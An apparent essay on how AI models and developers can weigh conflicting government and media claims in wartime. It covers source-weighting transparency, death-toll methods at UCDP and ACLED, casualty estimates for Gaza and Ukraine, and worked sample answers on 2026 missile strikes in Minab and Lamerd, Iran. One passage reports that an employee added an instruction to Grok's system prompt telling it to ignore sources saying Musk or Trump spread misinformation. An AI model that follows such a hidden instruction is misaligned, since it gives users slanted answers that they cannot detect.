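The most useful safeguard is to apply the same rule to every state. To check that a model does this, a developer can borrow the method of Liu and colleagues by giving the model the same denial and evidence, changing only the country, and seeing whether its conclusion changes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), an open collection of 118 million state media articles, provides material for this test from many more governments than the usual two or three.

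Treating governments equally won't produce equal results, because militaries differ in how often they admit mistakes and countries differ in how freely reporters can work. Once the system has accounted for those differences, it should not treat a government differently because of which country it represents.

Publishing the weighting criteria lets outsiders spot a rule that favours one side. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework for model behaviour, and source weights should be just as open. Critics usually object that press offices would write their statements to suit the criteria, but whether that does harm depends on what the criteria reward. A ministry can quickly add headings and confident prose, but if the criteria reward serial numbers, original footage and access for independent reporters, it has to give people the means to check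 its claims in order to score well. Developers can still keep their methods for detecting fake sites secret.

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not look for. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow its rules. Such tests are useful, but they can't show whether the rules are fair, and the company is judging its own models. Reviewers of wartime answers would need the retrieval logs as well as the published rules, since a model can follow a reasonable rule while its search returns sources from only one side. They should also come from several countries, and none should work for a party to the conflict.

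A public log of changes matters most during a war, when a company may have to alter source weights within hours. Keeping such a log is practical. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in its release notes that in January 2026 it accidentally lowered a setting for how long GPT-5.2 thinks, a change few users could have worked out for themselves, and that it restored the setting on 4 February.

In February 2025, by contrast, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. A log wouldn't have stopped the employee, but outsiders could have compared the model's instructions with it.

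Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason and whether a government asked for it. Where the law forbids naming the government, the company could still publish the number of such requests. It may need to delay some details so that propagandists can't use them straight away. Wartime changes should expire after a few weeks unless someone renews them, because a block that made sense on the first night of a war can easily stay in place long after better evidence appears.

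## Writing the answer when accounts conflict

Most users read only the answer, so its wording has to show how far to trust each claim. News organisations already have rules for this. AP's standard, set out in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, is to attribute any disputable fact that its staff did not witness, gather or confirm. A model that relies on retrieval witnesses nothing, so in a war it should attribute almost every disputed claim. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Readers need the same information about named sources, especially ministries.

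### What the answer should contain

When accounts of an event conflict, a model can assemble its answer in six steps:

1. Name each speaker and its stake in the matter.
2. Date each claim, because a denial from the first day may predate all the evidence.
3. Say what evidence the speaker offered and what anyone else has found.
4. Separate the facts that the parties agree on from the ones they dispute.
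5. State a conclusion if the evidence supports one.
6. Say what new evidence would change it.

In the text itself the conclusion should usually come first, since many people stop after a sentence or two.

Take the invented market bombing in Sarun again, as the evidence stood on 8 May, after investigators had examined the photographs but before the North's admission. Suppose also that the South's army has closed the market to reporters. Asked whether the North did it, a model might give this poor answer:

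> The South says the North bombed the market in Sarun, while the North denies it. The claims could not be independently verified.

Either sentence could appear in a newspaper, but together they omit the best evidence. This would be better:

> The North very likely bombed the market. On 7 May, investigators who work for neither government identified fragments in a resident's photographs as parts of a bomb that only the North uses. The South's defence ministry had blamed the North on 4 May, and the North's military denied on 5 May that it had flown near the town. Both sides have a reason to avoid blame, but neither disputes that an explosion destroyed the market. The South's army has closed the site, so reporters have not examined the fragments in person. Evidence that the photographs came from somewhere else, or that the South's ministry supplied them, would greatly weaken this conclusion.

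The earlier calculation gave 93%, but it used guessed likelihoods, so printing the number would suggest more precision than it has. Words are imprecise too. In Samet's study, Army captains interpreted the same label very differently. Giving the reason right after "very likely" at least lets readers decide whether they agree.

The better answer is about five times as long as the poor one. If space is short, a model can give only the first two sentences of the better answer, and the user will still learn more than from the poor one.

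Naming a speaker's stake fairly is hard. Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict* describes guidance that staff should call Gaza's health ministry "Hamas-run" when they report its statements. The label is true and relevant, but from the label alone readers learn about the ministry's motive and not its record, so many will take it as a reason to ignore the ministry's figures. A model that uses the label should add how accurate those figures have proved in the past, and should say just as plainly that the Israeli military is a party to the conflict. The same guidance recommends writing that people were "killed" rather than "died", and warns against using active verbs for one side and passive verbs for the other. A developer could quite easily test a model's answers for such differences in wording.

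### "Both sides say" and "could not be independently verified"

"Both sides say" is a fair description when the two governments' statements are the only evidence, as in Sarun on 5 May, but it misleads once someone else has found out more. After the Dutch court ruled on Malaysia Airlines flight 17, an answer that presented Russia's denial and the investigators' findings as equal opinions would have understated what the court had established.

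The phrase also misleads when the two statements differ in substance, as when one government publishes a list of names and the other says only that the list is unreliable. Readers who see "the two sides disagree about the death toll" will assume that each side has given its own figure.

"Could not be independently verified" has a different fault, which is that it can describe three situations:

| What happened | What the answer could say |
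|---|---|
| Checking was impossible | "The army has closed the town, so no reporter has reached the site." |
| Nobody is known to have tried | "The agency published the claim minutes after the briefing and cites nobody else." |
| Somebody checked, without a clear result | "Two groups examined the video but could not establish where someone filmed it." |

If nobody could check a claim, readers should know who prevented it. A ministry that closes a site and then complains that its account is unconfirmed deserves less sympathy than one whose enemy closed the site. If nobody tried to check, the lack of confirmation isn't evidence either way. An inconclusive check may count slightly against a claim, but only if that kind of check usually confirms true claims.

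A model often can't determine which of these applies, so it should write that its own search found nothing, and give the date of the search, rather than write "nobody has verified this".

An AI system should also notice when a news organisation has already done some checking. Thomson Reuters says Reuters editors assume that no footage from Ukraine is what it appears to be, and release it only after verifying it. A video published by Reuters has therefore been checked in a way that the same video on Telegram may not have been. The BBC's *Section 3*, on accuracy, likewise lets staff rely on an agency report only if a BBC journalist can substantiate it or the agency is reputable.

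### How two databases record deaths

Death tolls need the most careful wording, because people quote the number without its context. The BBC's *Section 11 War*, in a version archived in 2011, warns that first estimates of casualties often turn out to be wrong. It tells staff to name the source of contested material and, when estimates differ, either to give the range or to attribute a figure to the most authoritative source. A later BBC text keeps the warning and adds that such events often generate misinformation.

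Researchers who count war deaths have turned such advice into fixed rules. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, publishes a best, a low and a high estimate. The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines the best estimate as the total of the most reliable figures for each incident. If the coders can't tell which source is more reliable, they use the lower figure. The low estimate is the total of the lowest reasonable figures. The high estimate can include a figure from a source that may be biased, if the figure is plausible.

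Suppose a hospital reports 20 dead in a strike, the attacking army says 12, and the government under attack says 35. If UCDP's coders trust the hospital most, they record 20 as the best estimate, 12 as the low estimate, and 35 as the high estimate if they find it believable. If they trust no source more than another, they record 12 as the best estimate.

That rule makes the numbers more likely to be too low than too high. According to Pettersson, the true toll is very unlikely to be below the best estimate but may well be above the high one, since many deaths never reach the news. *The underreported death toll of wars* combines a survey of UCDP's own coders with a statistical model and finds that the published range understates the uncertainty and that the counts tend to be too low. So a model would be wrong to write "between 12 and 35 people died", which presents the range as limits on the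 true toll.

The program also records two pieces of information that news reports often leave out. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes a field for the original source of the information, such as "police" or "rebel spokesman", and a separate column for deaths of people whose status is unknown. An answer should also count these people separately instead of quietly adding them to the civilians or the fighters.

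ACLED, a non-profit organisation that logs political violence around the world, publishes one death toll per event. If reports differ, it records the lowest figure until a better one appears. In an example from ACLED (2019), the Sudanese army claimed to have killed between 41 and 100 rebels, and the database shows 41. Vague words get standard values, so "dozens" becomes 12 and "hundreds" becomes 100. An unspecified number of deaths becomes 3 or 10, depending on the scale of the attack. A report that mentions only "casualties" is recorded as 0 deaths, because everyone might have survived. A model that quotes ACLED's total for a battle as an exact count would be presenting some of these placeholders as real counts.

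ACLED treats a warring party's claims more strictly if that party has a record of inflating them. It considers the Russian defence ministry generally reliable about where fighting took place but not about how many Ukrainians it killed. When nobody else can confirm a Russian claim of more than 10 Ukrainian dead, ACLED records 10. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian losses* puts the resulting reduction at up to 97%. The cap keeps large invented numbers out of the data, but 10 is not an estimate of the deaths, and an unconfirmed claim of 40 dead would be recorded as 10 even if it were true.

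ACLED has no such cap for Ukraine because it has not found similar exaggeration in Ukrainian claims about particular events, though it says Ukraine's running totals may be inflated. This difference in treatment is based on each side's record, so someone has to keep checking both. UCDP makes a similar distinction for every government. Pettersson told DW in *Gaza casualties 'hard to deny,' conflict monitors say* (2026) that UCDP tends to trust the losses a party admits, but not necessarily its claims about its opponents.

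Neither database treats a claim as confirmed just because several sources repeat it. ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023) argues that adding sources can make data worse by amplifying any biases they share.

ACLED normally ignores running totals from hospitals or ministries because it can't link them to particular events. It made an exception for Gaza, where so few reporters could work that ignoring the totals would have missed thousands of deaths. ACLED's *Coding of fatalities in Gaza since 7 October 2023* (2023) explains how it used them. Between 31 October and 3 November 2023, the health ministry's total rose by 732. ACLED had already recorded 694 deaths in specific events, so it spread the other 38 over eight events with high but unknown tolls.

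ACLED handled an Israeli claim to have killed more than 600 fighters in Shujaiyya, a district of Gaza City, in the same way. It subtracted 29 deaths it had already recorded and spread the remaining 571 over 16 events. ACLED processes Israel's claims before the ministry's because they are more specific, so its notes are more likely to describe a dead person as a Hamas fighter, a status ACLED could not verify. Since May 2024, the death count from its own event reports has come close to the ministry's total or passed it, so the exception matters less.

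### The death toll in Gaza

Gaza's health ministry put the death toll at 74,808 in early December 2026, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll from Israeli genocidal war rises to 74,808* (2026). WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency, was relaying the ministry's figure, so it isn't a second source. A model can use the figure without adopting the headline's description of the war as genocidal.

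Gaza's health ministry first counted deaths using records from hospital morgues, which registered bodies by name and identity number. As Israeli attacks put hospitals out of action, it added deaths that families or the media reported, and the share of unidentified dead grew. *Counting the dead in Gaza* (2024), a letter in *The Lancet*, gives that share as 30% of 35,091 deaths on 10 May 2024. Some officials and news agencies cited the high share as a reason to doubt the total. The letter argues that the ministry had begun separating the unidentified dead to improve its data, and that the total was probably too low. Airwars often found victims whose names were missing from the ministry's list.

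The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counted eight lists between October 2023 and March 2025 and found that their completeness and quality varied widely. The ministry revised them heavily, left out dates of death, did not separate civilians from fighters, and blamed Israel for every death. ACLED also notes that some people on the list may have died from Palestinian fire. The lists are therefore a poor basis for establishing who died in a given week or who killed them. These problems cast less doubt on the overall total, because removing wrong entries lowers it while adding missing ones raises it.

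Outsiders can at least examine the names. In July 2026, according to Tech for Palestine, Iraq Body Count, a group that records war deaths, published the ministry's list of people killed up to 7 May. An earlier list marked the source of each entry, and Tech for Palestine found that committees, not the ministry itself, had supplied under 5% of the entries.

The best test of the total is a survey that didn't use the lists. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. One adult in each household said who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and what had happened to them. Of the 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. Scaled to the whole population, that gives 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had reported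 49,090 by then, which is 34.7% below the central estimate and below the interval.

The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research did the fieldwork. Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported* (2026) notes that the center's director, Khalil Shikaki, co-authored the study and has polled in Gaza and the West Bank for decades. Interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned displaced people from those places. The estimate assumes that those who stayed died at a similar rate. Nobody could report deaths in households that an attack had wiped out, which would make the estimate too low.

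An earlier study by Jamaluddine and colleagues used capture–recapture, a method that uses the overlap between lists of deaths to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. The study estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, and the ministry's figure was 39.1% lower. The study's agreement with the survey is encouraging, but two of its three lists came from the ministry. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites three studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry.

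The survey also does not support the most alarming projections. The *Lancet* letter had suggested that the war might eventually cause 186,000 deaths or more, assuming four indirect deaths, from causes such as disease, for each direct one. Spagat and colleagues estimated 8,540 more non-violent deaths than normal by January 2025, about one for every nine violent deaths. Conditions later worsened, so the ratio may have risen. Gript quotes Spagat and colleagues' conclusion that the ministry's figures are "conservative, reliable".

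In January 2026 the Israeli military, a source less friendly to the Gaza health ministry, appeared to agree with its death toll. *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* (Ayyub, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli news site Ynet that a senior officer, speaking at a briefing, estimated that the war had killed about 70,000 Gazans, "not including missing persons". *Haaretz* reported that the military had accepted the ministry's estimate, which stood at 71,667 on 28 January.

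The military's spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, responded that the reports "do not reflect official data". The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* calls this a denial, but the remarks it quotes don't dispute the number or give a different one.

This looks like a statement against interest, but the officers were unnamed, and their figure may not be a separate count. If they reached 70,000 by accepting the ministry's list, they were judging the list to be sound. That judgment is some evidence for the list, since it comes from an enemy with its own intelligence, but it isn't a second count. Lily Hamourtziadou, who has recorded war casualties for two decades, suggested to DW that the military might be agreeing to a low figure because it knows the real one is higher. A model should therefore write that Israeli media, citing unnamed officers, reported a military estimate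 of about 70,000, and should not shorten this to "Israel accepts the toll".

The evidence supports treating the ministry's total as an approximate minimum for violent deaths. It doesn't show how many of the dead were civilians, because the ministry doesn't separate civilians from combatants and the Israeli officers said they were still working on doing so.

In the survey, women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2% of violent deaths, so if nearly all fighters were men between 18 and 64, more than half of those killed were civilians. The exact share depends on how many of the 32,900 men of that age who died were fighters. If civilian men died at the same rate as women of that age, about 16,600 of whom died, civilians would make up about 78% of the total. The share would be higher if civilian men took more risks, for instance when looking for food or digging out neighbours, and lower if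 some fighters were under 18.

Israel's count of fighters gives another estimate of the civilian share. In January 2025 the head of its military said it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters. If that is right, civilians would make up 59% of the ministry's 49,090 deaths, or 73% of the survey's 75,200. ACLED notes that it is unclear how well the Israeli figures distinguish fighters from people who worked with Hamas or were nearby.

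The Irish Examiner's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* uses ACLED's data to report a much higher civilian share of deaths, but only for March to September 2025. ACLED also warns that its data generally can't show how many deaths each side suffered. A model should give these shares as estimates and state their assumptions, or say that the civilian share is unknown but probably above half.

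Even when a total is sound, its increase over a period can include people who died earlier. Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire* gives the ministry's total for 26 November 2026 as 74,772, which is 3,105 more than on 28 January. But the ministry's count of people killed since the October 2025 ceasefire rose by only about 1,200 over the same period, from just over 480 to 1,705. Most of the rest must be bodies recovered from rubble and older deaths that the ministry had only just registered. A model that subtracted one total from the other would get about two and a half times the ministry's figure for killings in those months.

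### Soldiers killed in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, figures for dead soldiers circulate alongside figures for all casualties, and they look like conflicting estimates of the same thing.

| Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,937 | Russia's defence minister, September 2022 | Russian soldiers killed |
| Almost 160,000 | Mediazona and the BBC, end of 2025 | Russian dead confirmed by name |
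| 275,000–325,000 | CSIS, to December 2025 | Estimated Russian deaths |
| About 1.45 million | Ukraine's General Staff, August 2026 | Russian killed, wounded, missing and captured |
| 55,000 | Ukraine's president, February 2026 | Ukrainian soldiers killed, not counting the missing |
| 100,000–140,000 | CSIS, to December 2025 | Estimated Ukrainian deaths |

Mediazona is an independent Russian news outlet, and CSIS is a Washington think tank whose estimates DW reported. The General Staff's figure comes from conflictdash's *How Many Russian Soldiers Have Died in Ukraine?*, an anonymous page. It is useful mainly for its warning that people often misread this number as a death toll. Kyiv has encouraged the mistake by describing the whole total as "eliminated" personnel.

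Models can also pick up serious errors about whose deaths a figure counts. In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that 31,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. Grey Dynamics' *Who's Keeping Count?* mistakenly presents this as the number of deaths Ukrainian soldiers had inflicted. A system that stores whose deaths a figure counts, as well as who announced it, is more likely to detect the contradiction.

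Named counts are minimums because they include only deaths that leave a public trace. Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and their volunteers look for obituaries, announcements by local officials, and new graves and memorials. They miss soldiers whose bodies still lie between the lines or whose families post nothing, and they can take months to find other deaths. The BBC has cited experts who think the list might contain 45% to 65% of the dead, which would put the true number between about 245,000 and 355,000.

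CSIS's estimate falls inside that range, but this is weak confirmation, because CSIS used the Mediazona and BBC data along with British government figures and interviews with officials. Shawn Davies of UCDP gave DW a best estimate of about 350,000 Russian losses. UCDP is more cautious in its published data. Uppsala University's *UCDP record number of conflicts between states* reports at least 94,700 deaths in the war in 2025, counting both armies and civilians.

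A list of names can also contain errors, such as duplicate entries or soldiers who turn up alive, so it is a reliable minimum only if someone has checked a sample of it. A list that passes can show that an official figure is too low. Journalists have identified far more Russian dead than Russia's last announced total, though most of them died after that announcement. In November 2024 *The Economist* reported that UALosses, an anonymously run website, had listed more than 60,000 Ukrainian dead by name. Two weeks later Zelensky gave the total as 43,000. If most of those names are correct, a model should tell users that Ukraine's figure was too low as readily as it would tell them about Russia's.

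## Two missile strikes in Iran in 2026, worked through

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab and later a sports hall in Lamerd, both in the south of the country. Evidence about the two strikes came out over several months. A fair test of a model's method therefore has to be based on what the public knew on the day of each answer, because almost any method looks good once a UN mission has reported.

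### Minab on 1 March

Iran immediately blamed the United States and Israel. President Masoud Pezeshkian said the two countries had jointly attacked the school and a nearby hospital, according to The New Arab. On 1 March a CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, replied that the command was aware of reports of civilian harm and was "looking into them".

Neither statement is much help in working out whose missile it was. Iran would have blamed its attackers almost regardless. If it would do so in 99% of cases where they were responsible and in 90% of cases where one of its own missiles had gone astray, the accusation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Hawkins neither admitted nor denied anything, and a spokesman might honestly not know on the second day of a large air campaign.

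Some facts didn't depend on either government's word. Several news organisations had compared videos of the wreckage with older pictures of the school and judged them authentic, so a model could state as fact that an explosion had destroyed much of a school. It was also public knowledge that American and Israeli forces were bombing Iran that morning. That made a strike by one of them the most likely explanation, but it didn't show which one or rule out a stray Iranian missile.

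X users claimed the same day that Iran had confessed that its Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the supreme leader, had bombed the school by mistake. This looked like much stronger evidence, because a real confession would have been a statement against Iran's interest and could have settled the matter. The claim was also believable, since Iran had admitted shooting down the Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

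Iran's supposed confession to the deadly strike on a girls' school was fake. Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls’ school*, describes its source as a screenshot of a Telegram post under the name "Radio Gilan". People sharing the screenshot said it came from an official Iranian channel, but New Lines Magazine reports that the channel supported restoring Iran's monarchy. A photograph that supposedly showed the misfired missile came from Zanjan, some 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains, which can't be seen from Minab.

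By 5 March one of the posts had more than 6 million views, according to RTÉ, and another claimed that the Iranian government had "officially confirmed" the mistake. The claim was still based on one screenshot. A model could have found reason to doubt it without waiting for fact-checkers, by looking for the confession on Iran's official channels. It would have found the president and the foreign ministry still accusing the United States and Israel, which a government that had just confessed would have little reason to do.

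A good short answer on 1 March would have been:

> An explosion destroyed much of a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February. Iranian officials say about 150 people died, most of them children, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed a number. Iran blames the United States and Israel, which were bombing the country at the time. The US military says it is looking into the reports. No public evidence yet shows whose missile it was. Posts claiming that Iran has admitted responsibility rely on a screenshot, and a search of official Iranian channels found no admission.

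### Minab on 7 March

Six days later, on 5 March, two American officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The Times of Israel's *US probe said to indicate American forces likely launched strike* (2026) reports that the investigators had not finished, that the officials did not rule out evidence that would clear the United States, and that Reuters could not learn what the tentative view was based on. Still, the officials were making a claim that harmed their own government, though they did so anonymously.

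An Associated Press report of 6 March in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted another US official who thought the strike was probably American. It also explained that, under Pentagon instructions, the military opens this kind of assessment only after initially finding that it may be to blame. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told reporters on 4 March that "we're investigating", which sounds neutral but was weak evidence of American responsibility to a reader who knew the rule.

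Satellite images provided evidence independent of anonymous officials. The damage formed a tight pattern consistent with a targeted strike and extended across a Revolutionary Guards naval base next to the school. According to sources in the Reuters report, the United States and Israel had also divided the work, with Israel attacking missile sites in western Iran and American forces attacking missile and naval targets in the south. An Israeli military spokesperson said they knew of no Israeli strikes around Minab.

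On 7 March, President Trump told reporters on his plane that the strike "was done by Iran". The only evidence he gave was his claim that Iranian munitions were very inaccurate. Hegseth, standing beside him, declined to confirm that Iran was responsible and said they were investigating. He added that "the only side that targets civilians is Iran", but did not say whose missile hit the school.

Trump's claim deserved little weight. He had a strong interest in making it, and it contradicted what his own military's investigators were reported to think. Suppose earlier evidence made American responsibility 90% likely, and that Trump would blame Iran in 60% of cases where American forces were responsible and in 90% of cases where Iran was. His statement then lowers the probability of American responsibility to 86%. A system that deferred to the most senior speaker would have replaced a correct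 answer with a false one, as would a system that recorded "the US government" as a single speaker and kept only its latest statement. The president, the defence secretary, CENTCOM and the unnamed officials had taken four different positions, so each needed a separate record.

The best answer that evening was:

> American forces probably hit the school, most likely by mistake while attacking a naval base next to it. US officials told Reuters and the Associated Press that this is the military's tentative view, though the inquiry is still open. Satellite images of the damage are consistent with it. President Trump said today that Iran did it, but he gave no evidence, and his defence secretary said only that the matter was under investigation. Iran's figures for the dead start at about 150, and no outsider has confirmed them. Identifying the missile would help most in establishing who fired it.

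### Minab on 12 March

The next day, Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, released a video of a missile striking the naval base. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, describe how Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, tested it. The investigators matched trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video to satellite images to work out the location and the camera's direction. They used the shadows to check the time of day, and found no signs of editing or AI generation. The missile was a Tomahawk. Britain, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands also have Tomahawks, but the United States was the only country fighting in this war that had them.

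The video shows a hit beside the school, with smoke already rising from the school's direction, but it doesn't show the school being hit. Bellingcat inferred that both hits were part of the same attack. Iran's state broadcaster also published photographs of missile fragments, and *The New York Times* found a US Defense Department code on them. The fragments are weaker evidence than the video, since Iran controlled the site and could have brought them from elsewhere.

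Trump responded, again without evidence, that other countries, including Iran, had Tomahawks. Hegseth objected on 10 March that open-source work was "not the place" to settle the question. But the Pentagon had published nothing to set against Bellingcat's published reasoning, which anyone could repeat.

On 11 March four news organisations reported on the military's inquiry. *The New York Times* gave the fullest account, which The Irish Times reprinted as *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026). The preliminary finding was that American forces had hit the school by mistake. CENTCOM officers had used target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency that still labelled the building as military. It had once been part of the base but had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed a sports field painted on the ground and blue and pink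 walls.

*US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) relied on two sources of its own for the claim that the data may have been outdated. A *Washington Post* report in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* cited a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) quoted an official who told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault.

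The number of independent sources depends on the claim. Reports from four newsrooms with their own contacts are good evidence that the inquiry had reached this finding. But all four rely on the inquiry for the claim that an American missile hit the school, so a system should count them as one source for that claim. The inquiry still deserves a lot of weight, because the investigators could see launch records that no outsider had, and they found against their own side. When asked about the report, the White House press secretary said only that the investigation was continuing.

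By then Trump had retreated. He said that he didn't know enough about the strike and would accept the inquiry's result. So on 12 March a model could have answered:

> An American missile almost certainly hit the school. Unnamed officials told several news organisations that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible and blamed outdated target data. Separately, investigators identified a Tomahawk missile in a video of a strike next to the school, and the United States is the only country in this war that has Tomahawks. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March but now says he will accept the inquiry's findings. Iranian officials have given death tolls ranging from about 150 to at least 175.

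### What came out later

Nothing published since has pointed to anyone else. On 16 July the research group Forensic Architecture and the broadcaster Sky News published a reconstruction of the attack. Missiles hit nine places within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building struck. More strikes followed that afternoon, after Iranian media had begun reporting that a school was in ruins. Forensic Architecture argued that American forces therefore had a chance to notice their mistake.

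In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's. The mission had also found grounds to accuse Iran's own government of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss as Tehran's ally. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. That conclusion and the finding of a mistake can both be true if the planners aimed at the building because they thought it was military, which the mission called reckless.

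American officials have conceded much more in private than in public. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, reported for the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. Trump said in late June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible. The official position recorded by Airwars (2026) is somewhere in between. As of June, the US had not admitted harming civilians but had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The US thereby conceded the time and place, and a model can quote the statement as a partial admission as long as it doesn't call it a confession.

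The Pentagon's own report remains the largest gap. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report from July that the military had delayed a routine review. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had known within hours that American forces were responsible, and described a "cascade of preventable failures". Iranian state media carried the same account in PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026).

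Two more pages appeared in October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Both outlets are hostile to the administration. Crust News credits Bloomberg with reporting that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A model can use that fact, credit Bloomberg, and leave out "massacre" and "buries". The report had still not appeared by early December. A report that cleared American forces would probably have come out sooner, so the delay counts slightly against them, though the case against them is strong without it.

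An answer today can be shorter and firmer:

American forces hit the school with Tomahawk missiles on 28 February 2026, apparently because old target data marked it as part of a neighbouring naval base. A UN mission and several independent investigations found the United States responsible, and US officials have told reporters that the military's own inquiry did too. Minab's prosecutor says the strike killed 156 people, including 120 children. The UN mission called it a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its report, and the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

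### Iran's claims, scored separately

Iran was right about who did it, but the accuracy of its account varied widely from claim to claim.

| Iran's claim | How it held up |
|---|---|
| A missile strike wrecked a school with children inside | Correct, and videos supported it within a day |
| The United States was responsible | Correct |
| Israel took part in the strike | No public evidence for it |
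| The attackers set out to kill children | Not established; the evidence points to recklessness |
| 168 people died | About 8% above the later official figure of 156 |
| The dead were schoolgirls | Wrong; they included 73 boys, 47 girls and 35 adults |

The totals were fairly accurate for a count that began in the rubble, but the descriptions of the victims were much less so. On 1 March the prosecutor's office in Minab said that 150 schoolgirls had died, more than three times the number of girls in the final count. Iran's ambassador in Geneva spoke of 150 students, when 120 had died. But on 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency, Mizan, published a breakdown of 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents. Its total for children matched the final one exactly. This state-controlled outlet was at least eight days ahead of the independent press in showing that the school had boys as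 well as girls. Reuters, NPR and PolitiFact were all still writing about a "girls' school" on 11 March, though it taught boys and girls on separate floors.

The prosecutor announced a death toll of 156 in April. This figure deserves more trust than the earlier ones partly because it is lower, and a government accusing its enemy of a massacre gains nothing by reducing the toll. Airwars' count of at least 157 supports it, though Airwars presumably got some of its information from Iranian records too.

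The higher figure, 168, stayed in use after the prosecutor corrected it. Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins before the World Cup, and PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) still gave 168 in July, three months after the correction. In September, Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), a Persian-language report from an Afghan news agency, credited Bloomberg's investigation and put the toll at 268 children. That is probably a mistake for 168, and it also counts the adults who died as children. A model should look for the latest figure from a source that did its own count. Averaging the figures it found, or taking the newest, would have moved it away from the truth.

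American claims need the same treatment. Hawkins was presumably telling the truth that the command was looking into the reports, though if Bloomberg is right, others in the military already knew the answer. Trump's claim about Iran was false. Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American forces would not deliberately target civilians or a school, and the evidence of a mistaken target is consistent with that. But a lack of intent would not rebut the UN mission's charge of recklessness, and neither man's statement addressed whose missile it was.

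### Lamerd

The sports hall strike killed 21 people, four of them children, while a girls' volleyball team was using the building. It got far less attention than the Minab strike, and the detailed evidence came only a month later. On 28 March BBC Verify, the BBC's verification unit, reported that experts who had examined a video thought the missile was probably American. *The New York Times* then identified it as a Precision Strike Missile, a new American ballistic missile. The missile in the video explodes in mid-air, and the Precision Strike Missile is built to burst above its target and scatter tungsten pellets. An unnamed US official confirmed the identification to the newspaper.

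CENTCOM had said almost nothing in public about Minab, but it issued a flat denial about Lamerd that included three specific claims. Outsiders could check some of these claims much more fully than others.

| Claim in the denial | How an outsider could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US forces launched nothing into Lamerd or within 30 miles of it that day | Only indirectly, since the launch records are secret | No outsider has seen the records |
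| The missile in the video is about twice as long as a Precision Strike Missile | By measuring the video against objects of known size | Uncertain, since blur can stretch a fast missile in a security camera's frame |
| It looks like an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile | By comparing the video with pictures of a Hoveyzeh | Weapons specialists rejected it |

The evidence strongly contradicted the third claim. A Hoveyzeh has wings and an external engine. An expert at McKenzie Intelligence, a British firm, told the BBC that the missile in the video had neither, but did have small forward fins like those of the American weapon. The Hoveyzeh also isn't known to burst in the air. If CENTCOM had said only that it takes such reports seriously, as it did after Minab, nobody could have disproved its statement.

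This is why a detailed denial should get more weight at first, and why it should count against the denial if a detail proves wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the video analysis had made American responsibility 85% likely, and that a military might issue a denial this specific in 20% of cases where it had made the strike and in 60% of cases where it hadn't. The denial lowers the probability to 65%, a much bigger drop than a routine denial would cause. Specialists then reject the claim that the missile was a Hoveyzeh. They used the same video, so their finding isn't wholly new evidence, but if they would be four times as likely to reject the claim when the missile was American, the probability rises to 88%.

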